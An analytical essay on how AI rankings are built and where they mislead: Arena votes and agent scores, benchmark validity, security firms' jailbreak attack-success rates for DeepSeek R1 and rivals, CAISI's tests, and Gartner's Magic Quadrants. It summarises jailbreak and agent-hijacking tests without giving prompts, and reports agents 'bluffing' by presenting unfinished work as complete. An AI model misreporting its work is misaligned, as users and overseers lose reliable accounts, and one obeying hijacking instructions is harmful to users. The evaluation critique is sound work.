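Even a fair contest would measure only what visitors prefer, and they like long answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the academic group that started Arena, estimated how much by adding each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry calculation. This effectively gives length its own rating. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the model.

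Length mattered far more than the other style features, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. Correcting for style moved OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Llama 4 fell from 2nd to 5th under the same correction, so style explains some of its success but perhaps not most of it.

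The correction is imperfect, as LMSYS acknowledged. A model that explains its reasoning will write longer answers and may also get more of them right, so penalising length can also penalise quality. Only an experiment that varied length independently of quality could separate their effects. Arena has since found other irrelevant influences on votes. When it began turning some ordinary chats into battles in 2026, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also produced the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

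Voters also choose the questions. Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and in one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Prompts in languages other than English grew from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model could rise in the rankings because more Russians had joined. To address this, Arena has published separate rankings since November 2025 for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These rankings are more useful to a hospital or a law firm than the overall table, though they are based on fewer votes.

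A more basic problem is that people often ask about things they don't know. A visitor who asks about a drug's side effects may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward right one. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that counts factual accuracy as well as preference, in effect conceding that votes alone don't capture accuracy. The same month it introduced AutoEval scores, provisional ratings for models that don't yet have enough votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these scores come from models trained on millions of past votes. They are quick to produce, but they presumably reflect past voters' tastes, including any preference for longer answers.

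### From answers to tasks

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, models that carry out a job in many steps by running commands, searching the web and writing files. Arena did not use paired votes for it. Each session gets one model at random, the visitor works with it, and Arena records what happens. The first version used five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
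- whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages
- whether the agent fixes a mistake after a correction
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena assigns models to visitors at random, so differences in results can't come from harder jobs going to particular models. A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average expected if every model were equally likely to get the job. For example, if users approved 70% of one model's tasks and 60% across all models, that model would score +10 on that signal. Arena averages the signals to produce the overall ranking.

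This fixes many problems. People are judging work they wanted done, often over many turns, and if they asked for a program, they can see whether it runs. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. Agents used at least one tool in three-quarters of the sessions. A model's score doesn't depend on which other models it was compared with. Arena now lists costs too, which buyers need and can't get from votes. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of +12.19% at $1.78 a task and GPT 5.5, on its "High" setting, +7.73% at $0.74. Many companies would reasonably choose GPT 5.5 for its lower cost.

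But the new signals have had problems too. Until 30 September the correction signal counted only what happened after a user had complained, so an agent that made no mistakes earned nothing, while one that made ten and fixed nine would do well. The signal for failed commands had the same flaw, and it sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search as an error. Arena rewrote both within two weeks and reported that many models had moved on the command-line ranking. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements, an update on 18 November dropped the signal for nonexistent tools. Arena deserves credit for explaining the changes, but anyone who used the summer's rankings was relying partly on flawed signals.

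Users can also mark a task a success without noticing that it is unfinished. Arena observed that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing" and now scores on its alignment leaderboard. Randomisation does not correct for private testing, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates an agent's result just as it inflates a chatbot's.

### Peer-reviewed benchmarks have similar faults

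Academic tests are not necessarily much sounder. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers, narrowed them by keyword and with the help of an AI model, and had 29 experts select and assess the final set. The experts recorded each benchmark's intended subject of measurement, tasks, scoring method and the conclusions its makers drew.

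Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

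These percentages are somewhat rough, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also stops at 2024 and does not cover commercial leaderboards. It does show that passing peer review is weak evidence of construct validity, which weakens the argument that Arena's main fault is being grey literature. Arena does better than most of the 445 in that it publishes margins of error and takes its prompts from people who wanted an answer.

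Arena does worse at defining what it measures. Bean and colleagues' first recommendation is to say exactly what a test measures and to score its parts separately, whereas a vote on Arena can reflect accuracy, tone, length or speed. Comparing tests can help show which of these matters. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests of the same ability should give similar results and agree less with tests of other abilities. Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that is partly to be expected because its prompts came from Arena. In a more informative experiment by Cohere, training on Arena's data doubled a model's success on Arena-Hard but did not improve its exam results, so a high score on one is a poor guide to the other.

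## How security companies turn attack tests into safety scores

A model that Arena's visitors rate highly can still help someone write malware, so buyers who worry about misuse look for a different kind of score. Security companies provide one by attacking a model many times and publishing its attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This rate depends mostly on choices the testers make beforehand, such as which requests to make, how often to try each one and who judges the answers.

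The term "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate usually counts goals, not attacks. If a tester asks for a phishing website and gets one on the fortieth try, many reports record one success out of one goal.

### Choices behind the number

Testers start with a list of harmful requests, but some lists include many harmless ones. Chouldechova's team at Microsoft examined 160 prompts written for a large academic study of jailbreaks. The prompts were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. The models in the jailbreak study answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack, and these rates reflect the choice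 of prompts more than the safety of the models.

The number of tries matters even more. Suppose a model gives in to a request 5% of the time. The chance that it gives in at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. In tests, Meta's Llama 2, one of the safest models in the jailbreak study, answered 31% of the 160 prompts on a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues put each prompt to it fifty times, without a jailbreak but at a setting that makes answers more varied, it answered 83% of them at least once. The comparison is rough because they used a slightly different judge. They also found a published paper that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for a rival, although the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one.

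Counting repeated tries is reasonable because a real attacker can try again, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has suggested that it may give more realistic results. But it is a mistake to compare a rate from one try with a rate from fifty.

Another AI model then usually decides which answers were harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five well-known safety tests and ran all 25 combinations of their prompts and judges on 13 open models. For one set of prompts, the original judge labeled 97% of the answers unsafe, while a stricter judge, which looked for specific harmful details, labeled 12% of the same answers unsafe. Swapping judges changed the scores more than swapping prompts did, though the researchers consider this only suggestive because they tested so few models.

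A judge can also be harsher on one model than on another. If a is the true success rate, then on average:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × a + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

Two models that each give harmful answers to half of all attacks can get different safety scores if the judge makes different errors on their answers. Suppose the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues use an example with these results, and they cite a real case in which researchers' judges often marked safe answers from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake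 with other models.

Finally, the testers choose the model's settings. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast over whole conversations and found that switching on its reasoning mode cut the attack success rate by 45 percentage points. A customer who bought the model because of a safety score measured with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off to save money, would have a model much more vulnerable to these attacks.

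### Three reports from early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Security companies tested it within days, and three published their results on 31 January.

Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran software that searched for a successful jailbreak for each one. The software also detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. All 50 requests succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, at a total cost of less than $50. The success rate was 26% for o1 and ranged from 36% to 96% for the other models, according to SecurityWeek, so R1 did only slightly worse than the next-worst model. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare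 much better".

This is a fairly good small test because Cisco drew the requests at random from a public collection, although it didn't state how many times the software tried each one. Cisco's explanation of the result is weaker. It suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but it had no version of R1 trained another way for comparison. DeepSeek may instead have put little work into safety. Cisco also recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails and noted that its testing method resembled the one in AI Defense, its own product.

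Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers more kinds of harm in less detail. Attacks on R1 succeeded in 83% of tests for bias, 78% for insecure code, 45% for harmful content such as criminal planning, 13% for dangerous scientific and cybersecurity information, and 6.68% for toxic language. Enkrypt AI didn't say how many prompts it used for each percentage. Some of its examples are also unconvincing. The sample prompt for insecure code asks for a program that stays in memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique on 1980s PCs. The company ran the tests with its Sentry Red Teaming product and recommended more red-teaming and guardrails, both of which it sells.

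The title of Enkrypt AI's press release, *DeepSeek-R1 is 11x more likely to generate harmful content than OpenAI’s O1* (2025), comes from a single comparison. A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the base rate, which here is o1's failure rate. An elevenfold difference should worry a buyer if the failure rates are 99% and 9%, but not much if they are 0.11% and 0.01%. In the full report, R1 failed 45% of tests, which means o1 failed about 4%. That is a serious difference, and the title would have been more useful if it had given both rates.

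The ratio also depends on the comparison model. On the same tests, Enkrypt AI found R1 6 times as vulnerable as Claude 3 Opus but only 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Readers of TechRadar's article *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* could easily have missed that the figure came from comparing R1 with one unusually resistant model.

The third company to publish that day, Qualys (2025), ran 891 checks on R1 with its own testing product and reported that the model failed 61%.

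Four weeks later Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, published a much more favorable result. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 37 jailbreak prompts, some from its private collection and others from published security research. An AI model sorted the answers, and people checked its work. Claude blocked all 37 prompts, as did o1, while R1 blocked 12 and xAI's Grok-3 blocked one. Holistic AI ran the audit on the platform it sells. It told businesses that they could deploy Claude "with confidence" and invited them to schedule a demo.

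Holistic AI tested Claude in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers. Promptfoo left thinking mode off for its security analysis, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025) ranked Claude second, with a risk score of 31.54 overall and 56.7 in its worst category, on a scale where zero is best. Claude may well have been among the safest models of its time, but it got a perfect score in only one of these tests.

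In Holistic AI's tests, R1 seems to have been no worse than OpenAI's o1 on prompts that weren't jailbreaks. The totals cover 237 prompts, apparently the 37 jailbreaks and 200 others. R1 gave 27 unsafe answers in all. Since 25 jailbreaks had worked on it, that would leave only 2 unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts. o1 blocked every jailbreak but gave 5 unsafe answers to the other prompts.

Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Holistic AI all tested both R1 and o1:

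| Tester | Test | Attacks that worked on R1 | Attacks that worked on o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 50 HarmBench requests | 100% | 26% |
| Enkrypt AI | Harmful-content tests, number not given | 45% | about 4% |
| Holistic AI | 37 jailbreak prompts | 68% | 0% |

They agree that o1 was far harder to attack, and disagree widely about how vulnerable either model was.

### How much could be chance

Cisco's 100% success rate comes from only 50 prompts, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%, the lower end of the exact 95% interval. This interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p^50. The lower end is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%, half of the 5% that the interval leaves out. Solving p^50 = 0.025 gives p = 0.929.

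The same method works for a perfect score. If a model's true failure rate is q, it blocks 37 attacks in a row with probability (1 − q)^37. Setting that probability to 0.025 gives q = 0.095, so a model that fails on nearly one jailbreak in ten could still have matched Claude's score. Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* lists GPT-4.5 with 36 of 37 blocked. That one failure lowers its score by 2.7 points but is almost no evidence that it was less safe than Claude.

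In Cisco's test, a similarly small gap of two prompts separates R1 from the model that scored 96%. The gap between R1 and o1 is much too large to be due to chance, because the interval for o1's 26% runs only from about 15% to 40%.

Enkrypt AI's ratio is the least certain of these numbers because its denominator is a small rate. If the company had used 100 prompts and o1 had failed 4, the confidence interval for o1's true failure rate would run from 1.1% to 9.9%. Dividing R1's 45% by those limits gives a ratio between 4.5 and 41. More prompts would narrow that range, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without knowing how many prompts were used.

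However, chance can't explain why Cisco and Holistic AI disagree about R1. Holistic AI's 25 successes in 37 attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 50% to 82%, and Cisco's interval starts at 93%. The most likely reason is that Cisco's software searched for a jailbreak that worked on each request, whereas Holistic AI used a fixed list that included well-known jailbreaks. Holistic AI's test was probably easier to pass, which is another reason to be cautious about Claude's perfect score. The intervals also assume that the prompts are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but a real attacker would use whatever worked. Cisco's prompts were at least a random sample of HarmBench, whereas Holistic AI chose its 37.

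The choice of attacks can greatly change a model's score. Cisco's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, succeeded 36% of the time, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Anthropic attacked a version of the same model with 10,000 generated prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known, and 86% succeeded. Anthropic was introducing a filter to stop these attacks, and a vulnerable starting point made the filter look better, which helps explain why a developer would report a worse figure for its own model than a security company did.

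### The government's tests

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sells no guardrails, so its evaluation of DeepSeek is a useful check on the vendors. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and the newer V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on local machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results don't cover any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service.

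The vendors were right that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the leading US models. Cisco's 100% was close to the government's figure of 94%, from CAISI. Enkrypt AI's ratio was close to CAISI's ratio of about 12 to 1 (94% against 8%), but mostly by coincidence, because Enkrypt AI's two rates were each about half of CAISI's and the two organisations had compared DeepSeek with different US models.

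CAISI's evaluation doesn't confirm Cisco's theory about cheap training. It also can't show that US models in general were safer when R1 came out, because CAISI compared DeepSeek with US models from later in 2025. Cisco's results, including 96% for one other model, suggest that many US models at the time weren't much safer.

The government also had an interest in the results. CAISI ran the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the results showed "American AI dominates". The announcement repeats Enkrypt AI's mistake by stating that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than US ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, without giving either rate.

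CAISI's more recent work is better, and it casts some doubt on the view that Chinese models are easy targets. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model on 30 malicious cyber requests, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It scored both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a compliant answer can still be useless. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

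CAISI also tried to hijack each model while it worked as an agent with emails and documents. It picked the best attack for each model on one set of tasks and measured the success rate on another, which avoids the inflation that private testing causes on Arena. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. But the model never refused in ten tasks on developing software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. CAISI had left the US models' additional filters on and added none to GLM-5.2. People would typically run the models this way, but it means the comparison is partly between filters. CAISI also warned that anyone who hosts an open model can remove its safeguards altogether.

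### How far safety rankings agree

Cisco's testing has improved as well. For their 2026 report, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and also attacked them over longer conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the attacks in conversation, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on 18.1% and 73.4%. Amazon's Nova models failed less often in conversation than on single prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate on single prompts and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversation, so which model is safest depends on how much weight each test gets. Cisco's leaderboard weights the two equally, which is simple but has no particular justification.

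The conversation results are also less precise than they look. The 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, took place in only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the margin of error is probably closer to that of 97 trials than 466. Conley and Chang warn that the models' ranking could change with more attacks or a repeated run, and that they tested the models without the filters and instructions a finished product would have. Cisco's post about R1 had no such warnings.

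Enkrypt AI and Lakera have also published rankings, but there seems to be no study of whether the vendors' rankings agree with one another. The best evidence comes from academic safety tests, which at first sight agree little. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four tests of AI agents. The rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a test of harmful requests, failing 74% of the time, and the safest on AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions.

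Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a model can be good at refusing criminals and bad at ignoring instructions hidden in an email. But two of the four tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both covered planted instructions, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 100% of the time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that very capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones. But then the same models should probably have failed InjecAgent too, so a fault in at least one of the tests seems more likely.

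Testing only a few models can also produce spurious patterns. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit of agent tests, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which suggested that models that did better on one did worse on the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Rankings agree much more when the tests measure the same thing. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a new set of adversarial prompts with a combined score from many existing safety tests, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. When the combined score included only tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, rose from −0.02 to 0.67. Ignoring ties, the two rankings then put about five of every six pairs of models in the same order. A leaderboard that averages jailbreaks with bias and toxicity, as Enkrypt AI's does,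 therefore shouldn't be expected to match one that counts only jailbreaks.

Even similar tests agree mostly on which models are the safest and least safe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their models under 20 of the 25 combinations, leaving out the judge that called nearly every answer unsafe. The safest model stayed in the top three, and two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals stayed near the bottom. The models in between moved around much more, and one built for finance ranged over nine places out of 13. Agreement also varied with the kind of harm, as the average correlation between different tests' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A hospital that chose a model for its privacy ranking could easily have chosen a different one after reading another test.

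## How analyst firms rank AI suppliers

Analyst firms rely mostly on what suppliers and customers tell them when they rank companies that sell AI. Gartner's Magic Quadrant places each supplier on a chart according to fifteen criteria. Safety isn't one of them, and Gartner doesn't publish the scores behind each position. Two suppliers sued over their rankings, and the courts treated the rankings as opinion.

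### How Gartner builds a Magic Quadrant

Gartner first defines a market and decides which suppliers are big enough to include. In May 2026 it ranked suppliers of AI coding agents, programs that plan, write and test software with limited supervision. To qualify, a supplier needed 500 paying customers or $25 million in revenue, according to Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents*. It also needed ten customers in at least three regions and 15% of its revenue from outside its home market. Gartner (2024) had required only ten paying customers for an earlier chart of coding assistants. The new threshold excludes young companies regardless of the quality of their products.

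Gartner then scores each supplier on two axes. Gartner's *FAQ* lists seven criteria for the vertical axis, "Ability to Execute": product, company viability, sales and pricing, responsiveness to the market, marketing, customer experience and operations. It lists eight for the horizontal axis, "Completeness of Vision": understanding of the market, business model, innovation, and strategies for marketing, sales, products, industries and regions. Leaders score well on both axes and Niche Players on neither. Challengers are strong only on execution, and Visionaries only on vision.

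The criteria carry different weights, which can decide the ranking. Suppose one supplier scores 4 out of 5 for market understanding and 2 for innovation, and another scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, both average 3. If Gartner doubles the weight of innovation, the first supplier's average drops to (4 + 2 × 2)/3, or 2.67, and the second's rises to (2 + 2 × 4)/3, or 3.33. Clients can set their own weights in an interactive version, which seems wise for a buyer who doesn't care how well a supplier markets itself.

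Analyst firms base their scores largely on conversations. For its 2009 chart of email-archiving software, Gartner drew on more than 1,000 conversations with its own customers, a survey of suppliers, and more than 70 conversations with customers the suppliers put forward, according to *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2010). Suppliers presumably put forward their happier customers, but customers can still describe how a product ran in daily use and how quickly the supplier fixed problems, which a benchmark can't measure.

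Other analysts review the draft, and suppliers can then correct factual errors, such as which email systems a product works with. Suppliers can also dispute their placement, but Gartner makes the final decision. They cannot opt out of being ranked, even if they refuse to take part (Gartner, 2025). This rule is sensible because suppliers with the worst placements would otherwise withdraw.

Forrester, a rival firm, publishes a similar chart called the Wave. It plots suppliers by current product and strategy, and Forrester gives its clients the score and weight for each criterion. Gartner is less open. One of its research directors wrote that an upcoming Magic Quadrant reduced nearly five dozen ratings of each supplier to one point on a graph, but Gartner doesn't publish those ratings.

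Many people can read the reports for free because suppliers buy reprints from Gartner and distribute them. Just over 4,000 subscribers viewed a 2014 report on network-monitoring tools, while online readers viewed the suppliers' reprints of it about 18,700 times. A supplier that ranked poorly has little reason to buy reprints, so people who read the free copies mostly get them from suppliers that did well.

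### The AI rankings

Gartner uses a lighter format, the Emerging Market Quadrant, for markets too new for a Magic Quadrant. Its November 2025 guide to generative AI model providers included one, labelled a pilot, which OpenAI (2025) reproduced. The vertical axis showed features and the horizontal axis showed future potential. Some suppliers completed Gartner's survey themselves, and Gartner completed it for others.

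| Quadrant | Companies |
|---|---|
| Emerging Leaders | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba Cloud, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Anthropic, Writer, Microsoft |
| Emerging Challengers | Meta, Mistral AI |
| Emerging Visionaries | UiPath, Cohere, Vectara, AI21 Labs, Orq.ai |
| Emerging Specialists | Adobe, Scaleway, Fujitsu, H2O.ai, fal, Aleph Alpha |

Gartner places eight of the 21 companies in its top group, "Emerging Leaders", so the label does little to help a buyer choose between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The ranking omits xAI and DeepSeek. Being well known may also affect a company's placement, since Alibaba Cloud (2025) quotes Gartner as writing that Emerging Leaders "typically possess visibility within the market".

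Gartner has since changed the format. By November 2026, its *Navigate Emerging Technology Markets With Confidence* described axes for potential to disrupt the market and potential to execute, with up to eight weighted criteria. The best-placed companies are now called "market shapers". A buyer therefore can't tell whether a company has improved by comparing its old and new labels.

In December 2025 Gartner named a "Company to Beat" in nearly 30 areas of AI. Gartner (2025) based its choices mainly on technical capabilities, customer implementations, potential customers, business model, partnerships and ecosystem. It chose OpenAI among providers of large language models, citing its research, its early start, demand for ChatGPT and its distribution through Microsoft. Menlo Ventures had put Anthropic first earlier that year, but both could be right, because Menlo measured spending and Gartner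 judged a company's overall position. In the trade press, *Gartner crowns leaders in key artificial intelligence races* (Mitchell, 2025) restated the announcement a day later and quoted nobody outside Gartner.

A supplier's rank can depend heavily on how Gartner defines the market, as its coding-agent chart shows. Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant* (2026) lists the chart's Leaders as Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI. Amazon and Google, both Leaders in the 2024 chart of coding assistants, became Challengers. Their products may well have improved, but Gartner was now ranking tools that carry out whole tasks rather than tools that mainly suggest code. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who have done fieldwork on analyst firms, argue in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) that analysts help create the markets they describe.

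These charts also go out of date quickly. Gartner usually updates a Magic Quadrant once a year, and developers release new models much more often. Two days after Gartner published the coding-agent ranking, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "significantly improved" its product since the evaluation, partly by adding a new model. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI has an interest in making it.

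Buyers who rely on news reports may get the ranking wrong. The headline of Haranas (2026), *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*, named four companies. CBINEWS's *Gartner发布2026云AI基础设施魔力象限* (2026) reported six Leaders, including Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. It said Alibaba ranked third for execution and fourth for vision, while Oracle ranked fifth for execution and outside the top five for vision. If so, the American headline left out a company that ranked above Oracle on both measures.

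### How much safety counts

None of Gartner's fifteen Magic Quadrant criteria or its six criteria for the Companies to Beat includes safety or security by name, but safety could still affect a supplier's product score. If Gartner weighted the seven execution criteria equally and safety made up a fifth of the product score, safety would account for about 3% of the vertical axis. If the product counted three times as much as each of the other criteria, safety's share would still be only about 7%. The real figure could be higher or lower.

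Readers without a Gartner subscription can't find out whether attack tests like Cisco's affected any model provider's placement in the November 2025 guide. Gartner's public summary of the guide doesn't list the criteria, and its general description of Emerging Market Quadrants doesn't mention safety.

Gartner's public comments suggest that it sees safety partly as a way for suppliers to stand out. It advised OpenAI's competitors to consider specialising in areas such as "responsible and ethical AI". It named Palo Alto Networks its Company to Beat in AI security platforms, praising the company's broad range of products, acquisitions, existing customers, distribution and contributions to security research. The announcement included no measure of how well the company's products stop attacks.

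Gartner is stricter about coding agents. To appear on the chart, a supplier must let people review and approve an agent's changes, keep detailed logs and control who has access. It must also guarantee that it won't train its base models on a customer's code without explicit approval. These protections are valuable, but they are product features and don't measure how the agent behaves. A supplier can offer an approval step even if its agent often tries to do dangerous things.

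Gartner also publishes Critical Capabilities reports, which compare products feature by feature. In one on coding tools, Khandabattu, Batchu and colleagues list "Responsible AI" as one of many capabilities, alongside prompt engineering and user experience. These reports are probably the most useful place for a buyer to look, but only Gartner's clients can see the scores.

In 2026 Gartner began ranking software for overseeing AI as a separate market. In June, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) announced IBM's place in the first such chart in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*. In November, Livingston and Ashoori (2026) announced IBM's place in a chart for managing AI agents in *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*. A company could buy governance software and a coding agent from Gartner Leaders and still not know how easily an attacker could hijack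 the agent.

### Research and paid advice

Besides barring analysts from coaching suppliers in paid sessions, Gartner forbids them to discuss specific scores or comment on suppliers' briefing materials.

Even if both sides obey these rules, a supplier that pays to hear an analyst's opinion of the market may learn what to say to score well for vision. Paid sessions can cover market trends, and Gartner describes Visionaries as suppliers that "align with the Gartner view of how a market will evolve". The software company ZL Technologies made a similar complaint when it sued Gartner in 2009, alleging that suppliers paid $25,000 or more a year for a basic subscription that gave them time with analysts.

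A second lawsuit revealed how Gartner had put one chart together. NetScout, which makes network-monitoring tools, sued over the 2014 report after Gartner ranked it as a Challenger. NetScout had refused to buy consulting from Gartner and alleged that suppliers had to pay to rank well. The Connecticut Supreme Court's January 2020 decision, *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, describes the evidence in the light most favourable to NetScout, as the law required at that stage.

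The analysts who placed suppliers on the chart also marketed and provided the consulting. Gartner judged their performance partly on the revenue they brought in, including consulting revenue. Rich, the former Gartner analyst, said that pay didn't depend on what suppliers spent, but that is hard to reconcile with this practice unless Gartner kept performance reviews separate from pay.

The order of events also looks suspicious:

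- On 2 December 2013 Jonah Kowall, a research vice president at Gartner, circulated a draft that had NetScout among the Leaders.
- On 3 December NetScout told its Gartner account executive that it wouldn't take part in an advisory day she had suggested.
- On 4 December Kowall sent a new draft, with NetScout on the line between Leaders and Challengers.
- On 5 December he sent another and explained that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control". NetScout had moved up for execution but further left for vision, which put it among the Challengers.

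Several colleagues asked why NetScout wasn't a Leader, and Kowall himself wrote on 4 December that it should "technically" be a Leader or at least on the line. But there is an innocent explanation, since almost every supplier's position worsened as the analysts adjusted the chart, and NetScout's position relative to the others stayed about the same. None of the messages linked the changes to what suppliers had spent.

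NetScout's expert witness tried to show that suppliers who spent more on consulting ranked higher. He found a correlation only when he left out the two biggest spenders, which had placed no better than NetScout. NetScout replied that both had done better in other Magic Quadrants, but this did not persuade the court.

This is good evidence that suppliers couldn't simply buy a place among the Leaders on that chart. It is much weaker evidence that money never has influence, because a small advantage for clients would be almost impossible to detect among so few companies. The trial judge had also barred NetScout from gathering evidence about Gartner's dealings with other suppliers, though NetScout did have their total spending and didn't appeal that ruling. A better test would compare each supplier's spending and placement with an independent measure of quality across many charts, and Gartner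 holds much of the data needed to do this.

### Why the courts called rankings opinion

Under US law, a company suing for defamation has to show that the statement asserts or implies a fact that could be proved false, so it can't win over a pure opinion. To decide this, federal courts in California look at the tone of the whole work, whether the language is figurative or exaggerated, and whether the statement can be proved true or false.

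ZL Technologies, which sold email-archiving software, claimed that its searches were faster, more accurate and more complete than those of its larger competitor, Symantec. Gartner ranked Symantec as a Leader and ZL as a Niche Player. Gartner had praised ZL's product but warned that the company needed to spend more on marketing, so ZL's claims about its software could have been true even though it ranked below Symantec.

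In 2010, a district court dismissed ZL Technologies' case against Gartner. Gartner's reports described its placements as its own view, and the weights it gave its criteria reflected its judgement of what mattered. ZL pointed out that a Gartner vice president had boasted of a "rigorous mathematical model", but the court replied that running subjective ratings through a formula doesn't turn the result into a fact. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), a decision that doesn't bind later courts. It noted that only one of the fifteen criteria directly concerned the product and that nothing indicated Gartner had tested any products.

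Connecticut's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about NetScout's placement. It also held that the report's written criticisms were opinion, although the trial judge had thought some of them factual. One criticism was that offering "only a hardware-based deployment model" limited NetScout's ability to meet demand for software. The court found the word "limits" too vague to prove or disprove. That seems right, but whether NetScout offered only hardware is surely a question of fact.

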